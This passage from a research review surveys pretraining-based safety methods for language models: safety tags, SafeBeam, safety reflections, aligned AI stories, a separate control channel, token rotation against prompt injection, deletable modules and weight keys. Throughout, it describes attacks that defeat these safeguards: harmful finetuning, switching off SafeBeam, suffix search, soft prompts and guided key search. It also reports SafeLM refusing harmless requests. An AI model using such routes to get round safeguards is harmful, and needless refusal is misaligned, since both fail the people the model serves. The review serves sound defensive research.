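The closest figure for ordinary decoding is 20.0%, from the model with the same data and no tag. If the tag does nothing without SafeBeam, switching SafeBeam off would raise the attack success rate from about 8% to about 20%. The tag may help a little by itself, but *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as substantially less effective without SafeBeam. Anyone who runs SafeLM, the model from this project, can choose the decoder, because the weights are public and the download page (locuslab, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*) shows how to load them with a standard software library.

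Compared with the matching untagged models, adding the tag in pretraining lowered the attack success rate by about 12 points (from 20.0% to 8%, a 60% cut), and adding it in instruction tuning lowered it by about 9 points (from 38.8% to 30%, a 23% cut). The final rate was almost four times as high with the later tag, but much of that difference probably comes from the other data. The model tagged in pretraining also seems to have been trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, while the other seems to have had standard pretraining.

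### Does leaving out unsafe text backfire?

The model trained only on the safest documents did 5 points worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

This is a weak test of filtering in general. The filter excluded any document that either of two classifiers scored 1 or higher, so one overly strict classifier was enough to remove it. Maini and colleagues designed the scoring to miss as little unsafe text as possible, and it often gave harmless documents a score above 0, so the filter would have removed a lot of history, news and health advice along with the harmful text. The gap is also small enough that chance could explain some of it, since two pretraining runs on identical data would not produce identical models.

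The versions with rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons started from the same filtered data, so they also left out the original harmful text. They still did much better than the model trained on everything. The results suggest that filtering alone is not enough to make refusals last, but they do not suggest that a model needs to read the original harmful text.

### The timing of safety data

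*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, varied when the safety data appears. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and each trained on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. The rewritten documents, refusals and other additions came in at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

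With ordinary decoding, the model that never got the additions was the least safe before instruction tuning, which agrees with the earlier result. The safest models before and after instruction tuning were those whose additions started after 20% or 60% of the tokens. After finetuning on maths, starting the additions at about 20% worked best.

With SafeBeam, starting at the very beginning worked best at all three of these stages. Korbak and colleagues also got their best results with labels from the start. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and found that safe and unsafe text, which SafeBeam depends on distinguishing, were easiest to tell apart in models that had seen the tag from the beginning. The one exception was GCG, an automatic search for strings of characters that make a model comply. Against it, SafeBeam worked better in models whose additions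 started after 20% or 60%.

Starting earlier also means training on more of the safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity can't be the whole explanation with ordinary decoding, because the models trained on the most safety data were not consistently the safest. A developer who plans to release the weights has to choose between schedules, because the one that works best with SafeBeam is not the one that works best when users switch it off.

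Sam and colleagues treat their model without the additions as equivalent to earlier work on filtering, including that of O'Brien and colleagues. The two are quite different, because O'Brien and colleagues removed one narrow subject and tested whether the model knew about it. They did not try to remove everything unsafe or to make the model refuse.

### Adversarial finetuning

Training on maths problems shows how easily a customer might weaken a model's safety by accident, but an attacker would train on harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested this attack in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, using two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, an ordinary one and a filtered one. They finetuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests and their answers for five passes, or 1,218 updates. They then graded each model's answers to 250 other harmful requests for whether the model tried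 to comply and whether the answer would have been useful.

The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to finetuning on average, and they were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Adding circuit breaking helped both models, but its benefit may be overstated because it used examples from the same dataset as the attacks. Training the models to give willing but incorrect answers to harmful requests was largely ineffective.

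This test compares filtering with no filtering under a serious attack, but it leaves out the tagged model and the models trained with rewritten documents and refusals. Maini and colleagues had found the filtered model slightly worse than the ordinary one after harmless finetuning, but in this test it was slightly better after harmful finetuning. This kind of filtering probably makes little difference to how long refusals last.

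Li and colleagues finetuned SafeLM on 330 harmful requests with answers and tested it on different requests. With ordinary decoding, it gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, and so did a model with no special safety pretraining. With SafeBeam, the figure was still above 60%. The researchers had also mixed a few of each model's original instruction-tuning examples into the attacker's data, as a provider might do to preserve safety.

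The two halves can't be combined directly because their harmful examples, test requests and graders all differ. A proper comparison would finetune the ordinary, filtered and tagged models on the same harmful data and test the tagged one with and without SafeBeam.

Li and colleagues also found that SafeLM refuses too much. It complied with 88.7% of ordinary instructions, versus 93.7% for their standard model. For example, it refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had not found this problem when they tested harmless requests on sensitive topics. Some of the difference may come from the instruction tuning, which differed between the two models Li and colleagues compared.

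### Safety reflections

Li and colleagues use labels differently, training the model to regularly assess its own writing. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to 100 words and had a small classifier add a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. An unsafe label also names the type of harm and comes with the token that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there. These labels always refer to the passage just before them, whereas Maini and colleagues' tag can appear before the harmful words. Li and colleagues' method works with ordinary decoding.

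The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, with the reflections in pretraining, instruction tuning, both or neither. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers when an attacker supplied the first 20 characters of the answer.

| Where the reflections appeared | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Instruction tuning only | 17.7% |
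| Both stages | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining had no effect without similar examples in instruction tuning. Most of the improvement came from instruction tuning, which takes much less compute, but adding reflections to pretraining more than halved the remaining rate of harmful answers. Frequent reflections also seem to help. In smaller models, the rate of harmful answers rose from 21% with a reflection every 100 words to 39% with one every 300.

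The method held up well against finetuning as long as the provider stayed in control. The provider mixed some of its own examples into the finetuning data and changed the chat template so that each answer began with the marker that opens a reflection. With both measures, the model gave harmful answers 0% of the time after training on maths problems and 7% of the time after training on harmful data. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails once users control the finetuning and the software that runs the model.

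### Stories about AI systems

A developer can also influence a disposition by changing the text about AI in the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different amounts of such text. For one version, they filtered out almost all discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly.

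The test described situations involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks, and asked the model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any instruction tuning.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
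|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding good examples worked much better, even in situations the examples did not cover. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

A model that chose at random would score 50%. So would one that always picked the first option, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to 50%. The aligned examples clearly gave the model a strong preference, but the results are weaker evidence that ordinary web text had taught it to prefer misaligned actions.

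The preference survived later training. After instruction tuning, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned examples. The examples also worked when added late. In a comparison after instruction tuning, the misaligned rate was 13.2% with aligned examples throughout pretraining and 15.2% with a tenth as many, added in the last 1% of pretraining. Adding aligned examples lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points.

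This disposition has no tag, so a host can't reverse it by changing a label. However, the test measures only which option the model picks, and the models were too weak for realistic tasks. Tice and colleagues found that the preference survived harmless finetuning but did not reduce emergent misalignment.

### Can developers withhold knowledge but only teach dispositions?

Maini and colleagues argued that models need some exposure to harmful material to learn to handle it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies only to dispositions, such as readiness to comply or adherence to a set of principles, and not to precise knowledge. That would explain why filtering worked so much better for weapons-related biology than for harmful text in general.

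There is a good argument for treating knowledge and dispositions differently. A filter can keep facts out of a model, but willingness to help requires hardly any special data, because a model can learn to follow instructions from entirely harmless examples. Those examples don't show which instructions to refuse, so removing harmful text doesn't create refusals, and the developer has to teach them.

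The experiments on dispositions mostly fit this view. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, adding rewritten documents and refusals to the safest data lowered the attack success rate from 43.8% to 25.1%. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples helped far more than filtering, though filtering still lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was among the best ways to make a model write less toxic text. Filtering seems able to change what a model does by default, even if it does little to make refusals withstand an attack.

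A disposition that has to be taught also may not last. After harmful finetuning, SafeLM and the model with safety reflections both gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time when run without their special safeguards. For an open-weight model, the argument is a reason to filter out dangerous knowledge, but not a durable way to protect a good disposition.

The evidence for the contrast comes from very different experiments. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters, weren't instruction-tuned and were tested on factual knowledge, while the models in the appendix had 1.7 billion parameters, were instruction-tuned and were tested on compliance with harmful requests. The biology filter was also much narrower than a filter for everything unsafe. If the rescaling objection is right, even the success with biology may be partly an artefact of how the researchers ran the attack. A cleaner experiment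 would filter a dangerous subject and an unwanted disposition out of the same model's data, then try to restore each with finetuning that was equally well optimized.

The hardest problem for the argument is that a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training 135-million-parameter models on invented drugs and their effects. They treated a statement that a particular drug causes heart failure as harmless, because a patient might ask about side effects, but treated an answer to the question of which drug would cause heart failure as harmful.

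Removing only the harmful direction did not keep the models from learning it. The model named a correct drug 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the start of an answer, and 43.2% of the time after finetuning on harmless questions of the reverse kind. When the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings instead, these rates were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%, presumably because the warnings still contained the facts. Rewriting is therefore a poor way to keep information from a model, although Maini and colleagues found it useful for teaching a model to refuse.

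Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both attack rates close to zero, but it also lowered the model's score on acceptable questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because some of those questions were about the side effects that the filter had removed. Safety reflections kept the score at 75.0% and the attack rates at 7.6% and 2.2%, but they left knowledge of the dangerous effects in the model.

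Insecure code poses much the same problem as the side effects, because a filter that removed the knowledge needed to write security holes would also make the model worse at finding and fixing them.

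## Can the controls be kept out of reach of text and of the released weights?

A control token is in the same input sequence as text that anyone could have written, and the behaviour it selects stays in the weights. Some researchers have therefore fed the control signal into the model separately from the text. Others have put the unwanted capability in a part of the model that the developer can delete or scramble before publishing the weights.

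### A separate control channel

Castillo and colleagues trained two models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, that receive the control signal separately from the text. Each model has an encoder, which reads a list of features describing the next passage, and a decoder, which writes text one token at a time like an ordinary language model. Every layer of the decoder can draw on the encoder's output, but nothing flows back from the decoder to the encoder. If an operator has set the features, an attacker's text can still pull the output away from them, but it cannot change them.

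Korbak and colleagues' models had two labels, whereas Mancelle-3B has 844 features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma 3 models. Castillo and colleagues discarded the autoencoder's unclear features and grouped similar ones together. They then split the training text into passages of about 256 tokens and used Gemma to find which features were active in each. For every passage, the encoder received up to 48 active features, marked as present, and up to 48 inactive ones, marked as absent.

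A model might ignore this signal if it can guess the features from the preceding text. Let C be the preceding text, Y the next passage and F the features. The lowest average loss a model can reach on the passage from the text alone is the entropy H(Y | C). Using the features as well lowers this minimum by

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

which is the information that F gives about Y beyond what C already gives. To increase it, Castillo and colleagues spliced the training data, cutting documents at 15% of the passage boundaries and shuffling the pieces that followed. The text often changes subject at a cut, so the model needs the features to predict what comes next. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at full strength and did not affect fluency. The model evidently learned to use the signal without splicing too.

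In ordinary use, nobody knows the features of the next passage in advance, so the model predicts them and passes them to the encoder. An operator can mix these predictions with other features or replace them.

### Attacks on the control channel

Castillo and colleagues steered their models towards 50 concepts, such as rental services, while the models answered unrelated requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how much of the concept it contained. An attacker then added something to the end of the request to get a fluent answer without the concept. There were three main kinds of attack:

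- **Suffix search:** another language model proposes up to eight pieces of text per concept and keeps the most effective.
- **Trained attacker:** a model learns to write such text by reinforcement learning.
- **Soft prompt:** gradient descent finds four input vectors, which need not correspond to any words. This requires access to the weights.

| Model and steering method | Score before attack | Kept after suffix search | Concepts removed by trained attacker | Kept after soft prompt |
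|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.33 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B, finetuned to follow steering prompts | 1.66 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |

The column for the trained attacker counts only concepts that were clearly present before the attack.

Pythia is the fairest comparison in the table because it was trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B, but with the concept in its prompt. After the suffix search, Pythia still scored higher than Mancelle-3B (1.41 against 1.23). Soft prompts cut its score to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B's stayed at 1.06. The separate channel therefore seems to help most against strong attacks.

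Castillo and colleagues made a closer comparison between Mancelle-400M and an ordinary decoder of about the same size, trained on the same source documents with the same recipe. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. But no method on the ordinary model had scored above 0.91 before the attacks, and these methods kept about as large a share of their scores as Mancelle-400M did. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the channel steers a small model more strongly, but much weaker evidence that the channel is harder to override.

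In the attacks on Mancelle-3B, the operator had fixed the features for the whole answer. If the model predicts its own features from the text instead, whoever writes the text regains some influence over them. Castillo and colleagues expect that deliberately manipulating these predictions would require access to the weights, but they have not tested this. A developer who wants to rely on the channel would have to fix every feature that matters for safety.

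The concepts were also topics rather than dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. A safety feature would often need to steer the model away from something. Reversing a concept's signal did this well, but describing in words what to avoid steered the model towards it.

The channel mainly defends against people who can only supply text. Whoever runs the model sets the features, so they can select an unwanted behaviour as easily as with a control token. An attacker with access to the model's internals can also weaken a concept by subtracting its direction from the activations. This removed up to 39% of the concept from Mancelle-3B's answers while they stayed reasonably fluent, compared with 11% for a prompted Qwen model. Castillo and colleagues did not test finetuning, which could probably teach the decoder to ignore the encoder.

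The channel has substantial drawbacks. Labelling enough text for a single training pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% and Pythia 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower benchmark scores to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Repetition does not explain the larger gap at 400 million parameters, where Mancelle scored 20.8% and an ordinary model trained on the same source documents for the same number of steps scored 30.0%. Even a smaller model with Mancelle-400M's decoder and no encoder scored 29.0%.

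### Marking outside text token by token

A less demanding approach keeps instructions and data in one sequence but makes them easier to tell apart. In *StruQ* (2024), a program puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of a structured query before it reaches the model. Finetuning teaches the model to answer queries in this format. The resulting models were secure against a wide range of injections written by people. They were also more resistant than before to injections found by optimisation, but not secure against them.

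Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token of the data instead of only its boundaries. Their software splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(v_1, v_2) \mapsto (-v_2, v_1)$$

The word "delete" therefore has one vector in an instruction and another in an email. The software assigns these roles according to where the text came from. If an email contains a forged marker, the marker's vector is rotated too, so an attacker can't supply the real marker's vector as they could in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

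Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and finetuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. For comparison, they finetuned the same models without the rotation, using special tokens to mark the instructions and the data. The table shows the average attack success rate for injections hidden in data.

| Test | Special tokens | Rotation |
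|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar format | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar format | 45% | 36% |

The rotation itself seems to cause much of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their unrotated vectors, the injections succeeded nearly twice as often. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to each data token instead of rotating it, hardly helped on average.

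The rotation adds no parameters, and the models were about as useful with it as without it. But the tests used single requests and did not include attacks optimised against the rotation. When users directly tried to override the system prompt, their success rate fell by 9 percentage points on two tests and by little or nothing on two others. As with the control channel, a host decides which text counts as an instruction, so the method does not protect against the host.

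### Modules that the developer can delete

To stop the host as well, a developer has to leave the unwanted capability out of the release. Filtering the training data does this, but the developer then has to train a second model if trusted users need a complete one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that produces both versions in one training run.

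Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes every token separately. GRAM puts a small extra module beside this block for each sensitive subject. With input h, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_{i} m_i\, E_i(h)$$

where E_core is the ordinary block, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. On a batch about virology, the model uses its core and its virology module. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it only part of the time (half in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core works well with or without one. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model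 learned from the virology text.

GRAM isolates a subject best when the core never learns from sensitive text, but the model is then worse at the subjects it is supposed to keep. Deleting a module removes much less if the core always learns from that text.

Roland and colleagues measured performance by comparing each model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means a model predicts a type of text only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. They first tested GRAM on children's stories, where the topics to remove included alien encounters. The finetuning attack used 128 short sequences from each removed topic.

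| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering. Finetuning nearly reversed MaxEnt, which trains an existing model to make uncertain predictions about the unwanted topics. The LoRA models resisted finetuning best but were worse at general stories.

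### GRAM on realistic data

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again matched filtering closely. The attacker finetuned on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and recovered about as little knowledge from the GRAM models as from the filtered ones.

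The general training data included scientific papers in the same format as most of the sensitive ones, so learning that format would have helped the attacker less than in the PubMed experiments. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions about it.

Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited, and O'Brien and colleagues' main attack used almost 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues also set a single learning rate for each model size, so Rosati and colleagues' objection about rescaled weights could apply. The experiment is decent evidence that GRAM and filtering are similarly resistant to a small attack, but it provides little evidence about how they would compare in a long one.

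The method also worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects and recovered less after finetuning. Part of this trend comes from the test, because the attacker had the same amount of data at every model size while the pretraining data grew about a hundredfold. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

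GRAM did much better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. With all its modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter must either keep or discard unlabelled text, and in this test it kept all of it. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text, so a module that already specialised in virology could absorb much of the virology there. But the labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of documents, and a module may be worse at absorbing material unlike any of its labelled examples.

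### What deletion protects against

If the developer deletes a module before publishing the weights, nobody who downloads them can turn it back on. Someone who finetunes the model has to teach it the subject again. A prompt cannot restore the capability either, though whoever writes it could include the missing information, as O'Brien and colleagues did with filtered models.

GRAM took no more training compute than an ordinary model, while filtering took five times as much to produce the five versions in the main experiment. GRAM has no such advantage for a developer who wants only one filtered model, because filtering then also takes one run. The four modules increased the number of parameters in the complete model's neuron blocks by about 40%, although the public version would not contain the modules.

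A developer could get much the same result by publishing a filtered model and keeping private LoRA adapters for the sensitive subjects. In the main experiment, these adapters matched filtering about as well as GRAM did, but they worked less well when several were active at once. GRAM's modules combined without loss, so four modules give 16 possible versions.

GRAM has more serious practical limits. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation. They also tested GRAM only on subject areas, not dispositions. A tendency to write insecure code would probably be as hard to isolate in a module as it is to filter out.

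### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the private capability in the published weights but requires a secret key to use it. The key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, not a piece of text, and the swaps affect about 5% of the parameters. As published, the weights work as an ordinary public model, and applying the swaps turns them into the private model.

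Swapping parts of an ordinary model would ruin it, so El Feghali and colleagues trained the model in both its public and private arrangements from the start. During pretraining on public text, the swappable weights learned only from the private arrangement, and all the other weights learned from both. This taught the public model to rely mainly on the weights that stay in place.

They then finetuned the private arrangement on private data, changing only the swappable weights θ_S, by minimising

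$$L_{\text{private}}(\theta_S) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{public, before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{public, now}}\big)$$

The first term trains the private model on the private data. The second penalises any change in the public model's predictions, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

The two arrangements behaved differently in models with 180 and 650 million parameters. After training on Spanish, the private model improved at predicting Spanish text, but the public one did not. After instruction tuning, the private model's answers beat a reference model's more than 85% of the time, compared with about 15% for the public model's. The private model also memorised 400 invented biographies, none of which the public model could recall.

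### Attacks on the weight key

El Feghali and colleagues tested finetuning by an attacker who had half of the biographies but not the key. After 100 passes over this half, the public model had memorised it but recalled none of the other half, just like a model that had never seen any of the biographies. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked a password-locked model with a single demonstration.

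This is a good test for hidden facts, because one invented biography can't be inferred from another. But it doesn't show that the key would protect a disposition. Anyone could make the public model follow instructions by finetuning it on a public instruction dataset, without finding the private version.

An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the whole key, because the larger model's key contains about 104,000 bits of information, compared with 41 for one of Si and colleagues' magic tokens. Having only part of the key doesn't help much either, since the smaller model recalled almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps.

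A guided search is more worrying. A single correct swap might make the private data slightly easier to predict long before the model can recall a biography. If so, an attacker who has some of that data could look for the swaps one at a time. The published weights also help narrow the search. A simple test based on weight size identified the swappable parts with an F1 score of 54% (100% would mean finding all of them with no false alarms), though it does not show which parts to swap with each other. El Feghali and colleagues did not try a guided search and offer no proof of security.

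They also did not compare their method with a model trained on filtered data. The closest comparison is with the model that had never seen the biographies, which resisted finetuning equally well. But a better attack might still recover biographies from the keyed model, which contained all 400 of them, and could not do so from the model that had never seen them.

A weight key stops someone who can only supply text, because they cannot type it into a prompt. It also stops a host who doesn't have it, unless they can work it out from the weights. Training the private arrangement on every twentieth step adds only about 5% to the pretraining compute. The smaller model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss on public text.

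The greater drawback is that the key could leak. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would be only about 270 kilobytes, so an authorised user could easily pass it on. A leaked key would work on every copy of the model, and the developer could not change the key on copies already downloaded. For knowledge that is too dangerous to publish, deleting a module or filtering the data is safer than locking the knowledge inside the released weights.
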